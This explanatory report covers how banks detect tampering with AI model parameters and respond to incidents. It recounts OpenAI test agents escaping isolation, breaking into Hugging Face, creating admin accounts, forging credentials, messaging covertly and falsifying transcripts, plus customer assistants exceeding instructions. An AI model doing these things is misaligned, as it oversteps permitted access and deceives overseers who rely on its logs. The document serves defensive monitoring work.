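Ordinary fitting almost never produces a coefficient of exactly zero, so a whole row of zeros is worth checking. Some methods set small coefficients to zero on purpose, so a rerun would also help show whether the zeros came from the fitting. Looking for zeros is easy, but an employee who knows about the check can enter 0.01 instead.

Checking a live model against its approved hash can't detect a model that the firm should never have approved. If Wu did test his models on misleading data, the live parameters could still have matched the approved ones. The people who approve a model therefore need to test it on data that its author hasn't chosen and preferably hasn't seen.

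Matching each write to an approval catches direct edits, because they have none. It catches ticketed changes only if the firm requires more than a ticket, which records only that somebody asked for a change. An approval should also name a second person who agreed to the change and contain hashes of the old and new parameters, so that nobody can use permission for a small correction to make a large one. The reviewer needs to see the effect of the change as well as the numbers. "Change parameter 31 from 0.8 to 0" means little to most people, but a reviewer who read "correlation with existing models rises from 0 to 0.8" would probably have rejected the request.

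The comparison should flag writes without an approval, which may be misuse. It should also flag approvals without a write, which may be updates that never reached one of the machines, as happened on Knight's eighth server.

Alerts on writes by a model's own author would probably have been the weakest of the four. If Wu was right that researchers often maintained their own models, most such writes were innocent. If a firm's researchers made 400 routine changes a month and one dishonest researcher made two, only about one alert in 200 would be genuine. The alert would be much more useful if it covered only writes that lacked a second person's approval, or only those that changed the forecasts by more than a set amount.

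It also depends on knowing who made the change. If the ticket system writes to the database under its own account, the author's name appears only on the ticket. Shared logins also make it hard to tell who changed a model. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025* describes SEC allegations that staff at the broker Virtu Americas could open a database of customer information with two sets of widely shared usernames and passwords. Virtu settled without admitting or denying the allegations, which concerned who could read the data rather than who could change a model.

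### Watching the correlation

The fourth check measures a change's effect on the forecasts, so it works however the change was made. In the earlier example, a model's raw forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with an existing model's. If the approved parameter of 0.8 brings this to zero, the correlation measured from n independent forecasts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A jump to 0.8 exceeds three standard deviations with only 15 forecasts. Forecasts for similar shares aren't independent, but a fund that forecasts thousands of prices a day should still detect a jump like this very quickly.

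Smaller edits take longer to detect. Lowering the parameter from 0.80 to 0.77 raises the correlation to only about 0.05, which takes around 3,600 independent forecasts to reach three standard deviations. Someone who lowered the parameter by 0.03 every month would reach zero in a little over two years. A monitor that compared each month with the previous one might never send an alert, so it has to compare each month with the figure from the approval.

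Correlation doesn't detect changes in the overall scale of a model's forecasts. If somebody doubles them all, the fund may double its bets on them, but their correlation with other models' forecasts stays the same. The firm should therefore also monitor the typical size of each model's forecasts and each model's share of the trading.

Correlations can also rise without an unapproved change, for example when a market panic moves most shares together. To check, the firm can run the approved parameters on the same day's data, much as a bureau can recompute a sample of credit scores. If the approved version has a correlation of 0.1 and the live version 0.8, the market didn't cause the difference.

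If Two Sigma could have run only two of these checks, hashes and correlations would have been the best pair. The hash shows immediately that something has changed, even if the effect is still too small to measure. The correlation shows whether the change matters, and can also reveal that a model that looked distinctive in misleading tests isn't distinctive in live trading.

Before paying a bonus based on a model's performance, a firm can also rerun the approved version over the same year and investigate why the live results differ. Wu's $23 million was roughly eight times what he said he had earned the year before. At Two Sigma, the check would have come more than a year after the first edits, but months before they were discovered.

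### When authorised access becomes an unauthorised change

Looking for signs of a break-in would not have helped detect the unapproved changes at Two Sigma. Nothing looks abnormal when a researcher uses a valid password to log in, from the usual desk at the usual hour, to a database that researchers use every day. The earlier definition of unauthorised access, reaching data or servers without permission, doesn't cover this case.

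Access settings determine who can open and edit a database, but most databases don't check whether the firm's policy allows a particular change. celFS could accept a researcher's edit even though the firm had never approved it.

A firm can bring the two kinds of permission closer together by making live parameters read-only for everyone and letting a release program write them once a second person has approved the exact values. Any direct write by a person is then an anomaly, and the alert for it rarely goes off, whereas before it was lost among alerts from routine maintenance. A few administrators will still be able to bypass the program, so their writes need to be recorded in a log they can't edit, with the hash chaining described earlier to expose tampering.

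The write log matters even more if a researcher tries to hide a change by restoring the original parameters before an audit, because the live hash then matches again. The log and the parameter hash stored with each past forecast still show the change. Investigators should copy both, and block further edits, before they question the person responsible.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 400 monthly changes, separate approval takes about 67 hours a month, which is little compared with losses of $165 million. Delay is a more serious drawback, because a model with a broken data feed may need repair within minutes. Staff can make emergency changes first and get approval afterwards, as long as the old values return automatically if nobody approves the new ones by the next day. Approval queues also need their own alert, or an update may wait unnoticed, as the new policy for the identity-checking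 agents did.

### Prompts, documents, thresholds and feature tables

In current AI systems, even more of the behaviour is set outside the code. Prompts, reference documents and thresholds are often kept in databases or web forms so that staff can change them without waiting for a software release, the same convenience that celFS offered. Each of the three needs a slightly different check.

| What someone can edit | How a small edit could do harm | Check on the change | Check on the effect |
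| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The payslip reader starts to count one-off bonuses as regular income | Hash of the prompt, without the customer's data | The same stored payslips run through the old and new prompts |
| Retrieval data (documents the software looks up and adds to a prompt) | A false policy note tells an agent that a certain supplier needs no approval | A list of approved documents and their hashes | Share of answers that use each document |
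| Threshold | A default ceiling rises from 12% to 13% | The live value compared with the approved one | Share of applications approved, and number of loans just under the ceiling |
| Feature table (stored inputs for a model, such as the age of a person's oldest account) | An employee makes a friend's credit history look longer | Any write by an account other than the scheduled job's | A sample of rows recalculated from the original records |

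Thresholds are the easiest to check and among the easiest to misuse. Suppose a sales manager whose bonus depends on loan volume raises the maximum accepted default probability from 12% to 13% on the last morning of the quarter and restores it that evening. A comparison at midnight would miss the change. But the records of decisions made under the raised limit contain the hash of the altered parameter set, so checking the hash at each decision would catch the first loan. If 2% of the lender's 10,000 daily applicants have default probabilities between 12% and 13%, the change adds 200 loans. It also lowers the share of applicants declined from 30% to 28%, a fall of four standard deviations by the earlier estimate, so a chart with limits for both falls and rises would probably show it the same day.

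A hash reveals any edit to a prompt, but not whether the edit matters. To find out, the lender can keep several hundred payslips with verified incomes and run them through each new version before releasing it. The lender should first run the old version on them twice to measure how much its answers vary between runs. If the new version's answers differ from the old one's clearly more often than that, a reviewer should look at the differences. The author of the prompt shouldn't choose the test payslips alone, or the lender would have the same problem that prosecutors allege at Two Sigma.

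Retrieval data grows every day, so one hash for the whole collection would always be out of date. The software can refuse any document whose own hash isn't on the approved list. That blocks unapproved new or altered files, but the lender also has to watch for deletions, because an agent that no longer finds the rule on large payments may act without it. An approved document can also be wrong, so somebody should read a note that staff added on Monday if it appears in 40% of the agent's answers by Tuesday.

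Monitoring who writes to a feature table makes more sense than hashing its contents, because thousands of values legitimately change every night. One scheduled program normally does all the writing, so a manual edit stands out. This check wouldn't catch someone who altered the program or the records it reads, so the lender also needs to recalculate a sample of the values from a source that the same person can't edit.

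An agent that processes a bank's change tickets by carrying out every valid-looking request would work like the ticket system at Two Sigma, but faster. The agent can usefully calculate the effect of a change and prepare the comparison for a reviewer, but its account should not be able to approve the change. Nor should an agent be able to approve edits it proposes to its own prompt or spending limit, since it would be like a researcher editing a model that determines the researcher's bonus.

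## AI agents and intruders in 2026: Hugging Face, South Korean banks and US banks

The unapproved changes at Two Sigma came from someone with a valid login, whereas in July 2026 AI agents broke into systems that nobody had given them permission to enter. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents to test how well its models could hack. Their main outside target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies published unusually detailed accounts of which alerts went off and when. These accounts are useful to banks because a bank that runs agents has similar servers, credentials and logs.

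### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the tests in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the isolation failed. In its technical report, OpenAI describes four occasions before and during the incident when people or monitoring tools noticed something.

| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
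| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service, revoked credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July |
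| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

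The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. It took both companies' records to establish who was responsible, nine days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's live systems.

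On 27 June the tool raised an alert and staff correctly traced the scan to a hacking test, so a lack of alerts wasn't the main problem. That explanation probably made the scan look harmless, because hacking tests are supposed to produce scans. A bank that hires people to test its defences can make the same mistake. It would do better to give every test a list of permitted targets and treat any activity outside the list as an intrusion, whoever is behind it.

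Information also failed to reach the right people. An internal team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but OpenAI says its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders of incident response in early July.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But an incident is easier to detect when the monitor's designers have already studied it. The June alert also reached staff two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued. A new rule that may help more than the expanded monitor expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

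### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software using a language model to sort security alerts discovered the break-in from a combination of signals. However, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the company's later timeline reported that several layers of security had produced signals during the attack, but the system hadn't combined them or raised their priority as it should have.

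The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected late. According to OpenAI's timeline, internal data was first obtained from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action came nearly 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

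Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking test. The agents also read search query records and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories.

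Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own servers. A bank should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

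METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face had believed the agents were looking for the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either way, they made little effort to get anything a thief could sell, so a fraud monitor that watches only money and customer data could miss an agent that breaks in to finish its task.

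About 7% of the agent transcripts that METR evaluated were false in places, showing one command where the agent had run another. All the falsifications were small, but METR could count only those it recognised. A bank therefore needs to compare an agent's transcript with the log of the system that received its requests, much as a lender can check its log against the credit bureau's invoices.

OpenAI set the period that METR reviewed and could remove non-public information, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise. There was so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's review did not cover how OpenAI handled its alerts, so the dates in the table above rely on OpenAI's own account.

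### The attack on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, an intruder used AI tools to steal customer data from South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike, a US security company, published its findings on 7 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the intruder reached one bank's service for brokers to track loan applications and another bank's mobile system for employees' work.

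Shinhan Bank reported that the attack affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) also reports 119 affected customers at Kookmin Bank and at least nine targeted banks, based on the banks' disclosures and local media. CrowdStrike hasn't confirmed a total.

Most of the published evidence about the intruder came from the intruder's own servers. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a single internet address, where a server ran ARTEX, an open-source AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses. A document in a public folder on that server led to a second server, in Hong Kong, which also had public folders. These contained session histories from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to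 AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the intruder mainly used the Chinese model DeepSeek v4.1-flash and ran two other companies' models through Claude Code.

In one session the user asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher with a degree from a university in Guangdong. CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the intruder. It has "moderate confidence" that the intruder speaks Chinese and wanted money, and hasn't linked the attack to any known group. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. TRT Haber's *Güney Kore bankalarına yönelik siber saldırılarda yapay zeka ajanı kullanıldı* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it was unaware of the case and opposes all cyberattacks.

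The evidence that the intruder used AI is stronger than the evidence of who the intruder was. Session histories directly record the tools used, but anybody can download a Chinese tool or put someone else's details in a CV.

The banks had much less evidence. Each would have seen only its own traffic, such as requests from an unfamiliar address and a loan service returning more records than usual. Comparing several banks' logs would show that the requests came from the same address. Sharing suspicious addresses within hours matters more now that AI, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, lets one person attack many targets in a very short time.

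A loan service for brokers can also refuse requests to look up an application that another broker submitted, since brokers seldom have a reason to do this. This check needs no baseline. A daily limit for each account is weaker. It would stop one account from looking up 25,000 customers in a day, but an intruder with 1,000 brokers' passwords would need only 25 look-ups from each account.

### Signals of an intrusion

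The table lists seven signs that someone, or some agent, has entered the infrastructure behind an AI decision system.

| Signal | Where to find it | Example from July 2026 | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual logins and new privileges | Login and permission logs | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | An engineer setting up a new service |
| Secrets read outside a task | Log of the store for passwords and keys | Agents read 956 secrets at OpenAI | A scheduled change of passwords |
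| New outbound connections | Firewall log | Test agents reached the public internet | A supplier with a new address |
| Unexpected processes | Monitoring software on each server | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers | A software update |
| Model calls at odd volumes or from odd accounts | Gateway | None reported | A new product, or retries after a timeout |
| Messages between agents that should be separate | Logs of every service they share | More than 70,000 messages and files | Two agents that need the same document |
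| Gaps or contradictions in logs | Comparison with the receiving system's log | False entries in about 7% of METR's transcripts | A logging program that crashed |

Most of these signals are older than AI agents. Elastic, which sells detection software, matched the stages of the Hugging Face attack to rules it already offered. That doesn't show the rules would have caught the attack in time, and Hugging Face had signals of its own that didn't lead to a quick response.

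An intruder who uses their own models, as in South Korea, makes no calls through the bank's gateway, so only the model's supplier can see any unusual volume of calls. The gateway is useful against stolen access keys and against the bank's own agents.

Messages between agents are the newest signal and perhaps the hardest to monitor. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service intended for something else, so a filter on chat messages would have found nothing. A bank can look for items that one agent writes and another reads when the two share no task.

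Some invented numbers help explain Hugging Face's trouble with priorities. Suppose one server in 10,000 is under attack on a given day. A new outbound connection appears on 1% of healthy servers and 80% of attacked ones, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 80. An unusual read of a secret appears on 0.5% of healthy servers and 60% of attacked ones, so it multiplies the odds by 120. Either signal alone leaves the chance of an attack at around 1%, and staff can reasonably leave it until Monday. If the signals occur independently, both on the same server raise the chance to nearly 50%, which justifies phoning someone.

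A software release may open connections, read secrets and start processes all at once, so the monitor should check the list of approved releases before it combines these signals.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires. A bank could set one by storing a fake database password that no program or employee needs. A single attempt to log in with it would then be strong evidence of an intruder or a straying agent. The bank's own security scanners may also trigger the tripwire, but the bank can list those scanners in advance.

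### How US banks are restricting their own agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks responded to the Hugging Face incident by reviewing the agents they had built themselves. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 November, describes banks separating agents from critical systems and limiting how long an agent may run and how much work it may do. The banks are also moving passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, and keeping test environments away from daily operations.

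The report relies on unnamed people, and for some of the measures it relies on just one person. It says no bank had been affected by an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The South Korean attacks don't contradict this, because a person appears to have directed the AI tools used in them.

A limit on running time is a policy control that also produces a signal of abnormal behaviour. If a payslip reader normally finishes in 40 seconds and the limit is five minutes, reaching the limit is unusual enough to investigate. OpenAI's agents had much longer to work, and some spent that time on tasks that turned out to be impossible.

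Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. The login system accepts the agent because the password is correct, so the bank has to look at where and how the account is being used. An employee's account should never log in from a server that runs agents, and a bank can write a rule to detect this without records of the account's past activity. Other signs are weaker. If an account opens 300 files in five minutes while its owner's laptop is locked, the owner probably isn't controlling it, but the employee may have scheduled an export earlier.

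The best protection is to require more than a password. If a login also needs a physical key plugged into the employee's laptop, an agent that finds the password in a document can't get in, and the log records its failed attempt.

### Why separate, short-lived credentials help

CrowdStrike (2026) says that hands-on intrusions at financial institutions rose 43% worldwide in two years, as attackers exploited trusted identities. The company sells protection against such intrusions, but the July attack also relied heavily on other people's credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the familiar remedies of granting as few permissions as possible, using credentials that soon expire, and monitoring the accounts that software uses.

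Separate credentials make detection easier because they give each agent a narrow baseline. Suppose 40 agents at a lender share one account, which opens 10,000 applicants' files a day. If one agent opens 50 files it doesn't need, the account's total rises by 0.5%, and nobody notices. If the agent that reads payslips instead gets a new credential for every application, which works for 15 minutes and only for that applicant's documents, its first request for another applicant's file fails, and the log records which agent made the request and for which task.

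Expiry also limits how long a stolen credential works. A 15-minute credential stolen at a random moment works for seven and a half minutes on average, whereas a password that changes every 90 days would work for 45 days.

Many of OpenAI's workloads had shared one credential for the service that the agents misused. The company removed that credential from new workloads after the early July break-in, but the agents were back on the internet within days, so better credentials can't replace isolation.

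Services that issue credentials also become targets. During the incident, agents stole a key that a service used to sign its credentials and used it to forge an administrator's credential. The service accepted the forgery because the signature was valid. A bank can detect this by comparing the credentials its systems accept with the issuing service's records. Any accepted credential that was never issued is a forgery. The records have to be kept in a separate store, or the intruder can add an entry for the forged credential.

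### Testing kill switches and backup processes

According to Business Standard, banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify every process it had created. Identifying the processes is harder than disconnecting the agent. When OpenAI began its clean-up on 20 July, it had to remove the administrator accounts, stop six groups of programs that the agents had started and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. One set of agents had regained administrator access on 19 July with key material left over from the earlier attack, so a kill switch also has to cancel any key the agent may have seen.

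It also needs a complete inventory. OpenAI's staff reported that all work with the models involved had stopped by 23 July, but six days later they found another version still running.

A bank can test its switch with a harmless agent that starts a second program, creates an account and schedules a job for the next hour. Staff then use the switch and count what is still active. The switch shouldn't depend on credentials the agent could reach. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool.

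Shutting down an agent stops useful work, so banks are testing backup processes for lending, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Suppose a lender's agents process 2,000 applications a day and its staff can manage 400. A two-day shutdown leaves a backlog of 3,200. If the agents return with 10% spare capacity, or 200 applications a day, they need 16 days to clear it. A one-hour test wouldn't reveal this delay or show whether staff who now see only difficult cases can still process ordinary ones quickly.

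Banks also need to test restarting their systems. Khaleej Times reports that supervisors want euro zone banks to be able to switch systems off and on again in a controlled way.

### Customers' assistants with customers' passwords

Banks have less control over agents that belong to their customers. In the autumn of 2026 the news site Axios reported that US banks had found outside AI assistants in customer accounts, and that some of these assistants appeared to go beyond their users' instructions. Mother Jones describes one route, in which Meta's assistant Muse connects through Plaid, a data-sharing service that many customers give their bank passwords to. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* adds that some agents had contacted banks' call centres.

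The scale isn't clear. Axios gave no number of accounts and identified no confirmed losses, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab, a broker, turns away major agents "tens and twenties" of times a week, according to its chief executive, Rick Wurster.

Banks told Axios that they struggle to tell a person, a permitted agent and a rogue agent apart. TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* reports that permitted and rogue agents are especially hard to distinguish. Software is often recognisable by its speed, its regular timing or the server it connects from. An assistant that works in the customer's own browser at a human pace shows fewer of these signs.

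Even a perfect test for detecting software wouldn't show what the customer had asked for. Suppose a customer tells an assistant to "sort out my bills", and it pays $900 to an electricity company. The login, device and payment are the same whether the customer owed the money or the assistant misread an old letter. A criminal who has stolen the password and uses an agent may look similar. Only the customer can tell these cases apart, and they may not check the account for a week.

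### Should banks block them?

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Schwab all restrict outside agents. They argue that a bank can't control another company's agent and that nobody has settled who pays for a transfer the customer didn't intend. Blocking also helps with detection, because any software that logs in with a customer's password is then suspicious. Once thousands of legitimate assistants log in that way, login by software is a much weaker sign of an intruder.

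The public reports contain much more from banks than from customers or the companies that make the assistants, but there is a reasonable case against blocking the assistants. Customers chose to use these tools, and a person who finds online banking difficult may depend on one. Banks are also developing their own AI services, so they have a commercial reason to keep competitors out. A block may also make detection harder by encouraging developers to make their agents behave more like people. Without a count of accounts or losses, it's hard to say whether a complete block is proportionate.

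Citigroup allows outside agents read-only access through approved providers, and Schwab is building connections that would let them see balances and do research but not move money. This is similar to giving internal agents separate credentials. The customer logs in at the bank and chooses what the agent may see, and the bank issues a credential for that agent alone. The bank can then identify the agent in its logs and cancel its access without changing the customer's password.

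Read-only access doesn't help a customer who wants an assistant to pay bills. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, argues that a person should stay involved whenever money leaves an account. An assistant could prepare the payment and the customer could confirm the recipient and amount in the bank's own app, which would give the bank direct evidence of what the customer wanted. Citigroup's trader quickly dismissed 711 warnings, and a customer who has to confirm ten payments a day may soon approve them just as quickly, so the app should ask only about new recipients and unusual amounts.

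## From alert to incident: response steps and reporting deadlines

OpenAI's experience in June showed that an alert does little good unless people respond to it well. A bank has to work out within hours what has happened, how serious it is and what to switch off. Some of those decisions start legal deadlines.

NIST's guidance on incident response is mostly about cyberattacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as something that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates a law or security policy, and all seven of its examples involve an attacker. An honest mistake that makes a model refuse good borrowers fits this definition only if it also breaks a law or policy, but the same response steps work for it.

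The 2012 version of the guidance assumed that incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. The new version assumes that they are frequent and that recovery takes weeks or months, so it advises firms to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

### 11:00: an alert about declined loans

An invented bank receives 10,000 loan applications a day and normally declines 30% of them. A language model reads the applicants' payslips, and a credit model uses the income it returns. At 02:00 on a Tuesday, the bank releases version 15 of the language model's prompt, which one engineer wrote and another approved. The new prompt causes the language model to treat every payslip as a month's pay. About 8% of applicants are paid every two weeks, so the language model understates their income by more than half, and the credit model declines 80% of these applicants instead of 30%.

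By 11:00 the bank has decided 3,000 applications with the new prompt and declined 1,020 of them (34%), compared with the usual 900 or so (30%). The increase is nearly five standard deviations for a sample of this size, so the monitor sends an alert.

The next step is triage, a quick check of whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. The analyst on duty recounts the declines from the loan ledger, in case the monitor is faulty, and the bank names one person to lead the response. At Citigroup, 284 alerts had nobody in this role. The analyst then divides the declines by product, sales channel and pay frequency. By 11:20 the analyst can see that the whole rise comes from applicants with fortnightly pay. The bank has declined 192 of these 240 applicants, when 72 would be normal.

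### 11:20: real change, fault or intrusion

Three explanations are plausible that morning, and each needs its own test.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real change in applicants | An advertising campaign for shift workers began on Monday | Run 50 of the stored payslips through the old prompt, version 14 | The old prompt returns more than twice the income for 47 of them |
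| Fault | Prompt 15 went live at 02:00 | Read the payslips and compare them with the recorded incomes | Prompt 15 counts two weeks' pay as a month's |
| Intrusion | An engineer's account logged in from an unfamiliar address at 01:40 | Compare the live prompt's hash with the approved one, and phone the engineer | The hashes match, and the engineer was on call at a relative's house |

Rerunning the payslips rules out a change in applicants as the main cause, because the same documents now give different incomes. It can't show whether the cause is a fault or an intrusion, since an intruder could have written the bad prompt. The analyst should take the engineer's phone number from the staff directory, because an intruder may have changed the one in the account.

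More than one explanation can be true at once. The campaign may have brought in more people with fortnightly pay, so the fault affects more applicants than it would have the week before. An intruder may also be active on the day of an unrelated fault. The bank should therefore finish all three tests even if the first gives a convincing answer. If nobody has ruled out an intruder after 30 minutes, the limit that OpenAI now uses for serious alerts, it's safer to act as though there is one.

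### 11:50: how serious is it?

Incident teams have limited staff, so Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents rather than handling them in the order they arrive. They suggest factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on its work and data, how far an attack has progressed, who the attacker is, and how difficult recovery will be.

The two factors about attackers don't help with a faulty prompt. A lender needs to know how many wrong decisions the system makes each hour and whether it can reverse them. This bank decides about 500 applications an hour during the day. Forty come from people with fortnightly pay, and the fault makes the system wrongly refuse 20 of those. The bank can reopen a refused application, but it can't recover a house that the applicant lost because the loan didn't arrive in time.

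The number of wrong outputs alone would be a misleading guide to urgency. The bank should still deal with the 20 refusals an hour first, even if its chatbot gave 2,000 customers the wrong opening hours that morning.

Any rating at this stage is provisional. The bank rates the incident moderate, adds two engineers and tells the head of lending, who has the authority to stop automated decisions. Nelson and colleagues call adding people or time "escalation" and involving more senior managers "elevation", and a bank can do either without the other.

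### Noon: what to switch off

The bank can contain the fault in several ways, and the quickest isn't always the least harmful.

| Choice | Harm stopped | Service lost | Evidence at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause all automated lending decisions | All 20 wrong refusals an hour | 500 decisions an hour | Little, if the servers keep running |
| Roll back to prompt 14 | All of them, if the prompt is the only cause | Almost none | The faulty prompt and its settings, if the old version overwrites them |
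| Tighten limits on loans | None; a lower limit would refuse more people | Larger loans | None |
| Send applicants with fortnightly pay to human reviewers | Nearly all of them | A delay for 40 applicants an hour | None |
| Cut the engineer's credentials | None here, but further changes if someone had stolen them | Any job that uses the account | Open sessions that could show what an intruder is doing |

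The bank chooses human review because it needs one new routing rule and leaves the faulty system intact for investigators. If its staff can review 50 applications an hour, they can keep up during an eight-hour working day. But 800 such applications arrive every 24 hours and the staff can review only 400, so they would fall behind by 400 a day.

Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how long each containment measure should last. The bank therefore sets the routing rule to expire at 20:00, when somebody has to renew it or replace it with a repair.

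A different diagnosis would change the order. If an intruder had edited the prompt, the bank would need to revoke the stolen credentials before restoring the prompt, because otherwise the intruder could put the bad version back. If the bank didn't know which applicants were affected, it would have to pause all automated decisions. For an agent that makes payments, the equivalent is to use its kill switch.

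Some organisations divert an attacker to an isolated copy of their systems to watch what the attacker does. This can produce useful evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment is dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. A lender could hardly justify the delay while real applicants were still receiving decisions the intruder had manipulated.

### 12:10: saving the evidence before a restart

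Investigators of an ordinary break-in copy disks, memory and logs. With AI they also have to save whatever determined the outputs, because a restart or a supplier's update may replace it:

- the exact model version, since a supplier's general product name may refer to a newer model tomorrow
- the prompt, the settings that control randomness, and the versions of any guardrails
- retrieved documents and feature tables as they were when the system made each decision
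- the payslips and the reader's original answers
- for an agent, its memory, unfinished tasks and permissions
- the records of logins and changes.

The bank can't copy a model that runs on a supplier's servers, so it should run its tests while that version is still available, save the answers, and ask the supplier to keep its logs. For a model on the bank's servers, a copy of the parameters may be useless in three years without the software that ran them. Nelson and colleagues similarly tell firms to consider the cost of keeping the hardware and software needed to read old evidence.

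Whoever saves a file records its hash, the time and their own name, and puts it in a store that few people can open. Nelson and colleagues don't expect formal custody records for every incident, because most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. A lender has more reason to keep these records, because Equifax's faulty scores led to official penalties and a class action.

A language model's written reasoning needs particular caution. In 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on sound practices for AI in finance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) objected in its *Response to Consultation* that parts of the FSB's draft relied on logs of this reasoning, even though the FSB acknowledged in an annex that the displayed reasoning may differ from what the model did. AIUC wants banks to rely instead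 on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results. That seems right, given the falsified transcripts that METR found at OpenAI. The reasoning is still worth saving because it may help identify which records to check.

### 14:00: restoring the old prompt

Engineers compare prompt 14's hash with the approved one, test the prompt on payslips with verified incomes, and then restore it. For two hours the system decides applications from people with fortnightly pay but doesn't send the decisions, and staff compare them with the decisions they made themselves. At 16:00 the bank removes the routing rule.

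Eighty of these applicants arrive in two hours, enough to show that the decline rate is no longer 80% but too few to distinguish the normal 30% from 35%. Detecting a remaining fault that keeps the rate at 35% would take about 760 applicants at three standard deviations, or nearly a full day.

Nelson and colleagues recommend using criteria to decide when to declare recovery over. For a lender, those criteria should include correcting past decisions as well as repairing the software. Otherwise the incident team may close the case on Tuesday evening while 140 wrongful refusals from that morning still stand.

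### Wednesday: finding and correcting past decisions

The bank searches all its records for the hash of prompt 15, not just Tuesday's decisions from 02:00 to noon, and finds that the prompt had already handled 5% of applications during a six-day trial. Including the trial raises the count of wrongful refusals from 140 to 260. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can make an incident look smaller than it is and allow it to continue elsewhere.

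Altogether, prompt 15 read the payslips of 520 applicants with fortnightly pay. The bank reruns their applications with prompt 14, using the payslips and credit reports from the original date, and a person checks any result close to the approval threshold. The applicants fall into three groups:

- 260 people whom the bank refused and should have approved. They need a new decision without having to apply again, on terms at least as good as those available at the time.
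- 156 people whom the bank would have refused anyway. Some need a corrected letter, because theirs gave the wrong income or the wrong reason.
- 104 people whom the bank approved. Some are paying too much, because the understated income raised their interest rate.

If 60 of the approved borrowers pay two percentage points too much on loans of €15,000, each loses up to €300 in the first year. The bank has to refund the excess interest they have already paid and lower the rate for the remaining years.

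Refused applicants are harder to compensate. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price, and the bank could offer to pay the difference. It should contact people with an approaching deadline, such as a house purchase, before it finishes analysing every case. At Equifax, the warning came after many of the affected loans had closed.

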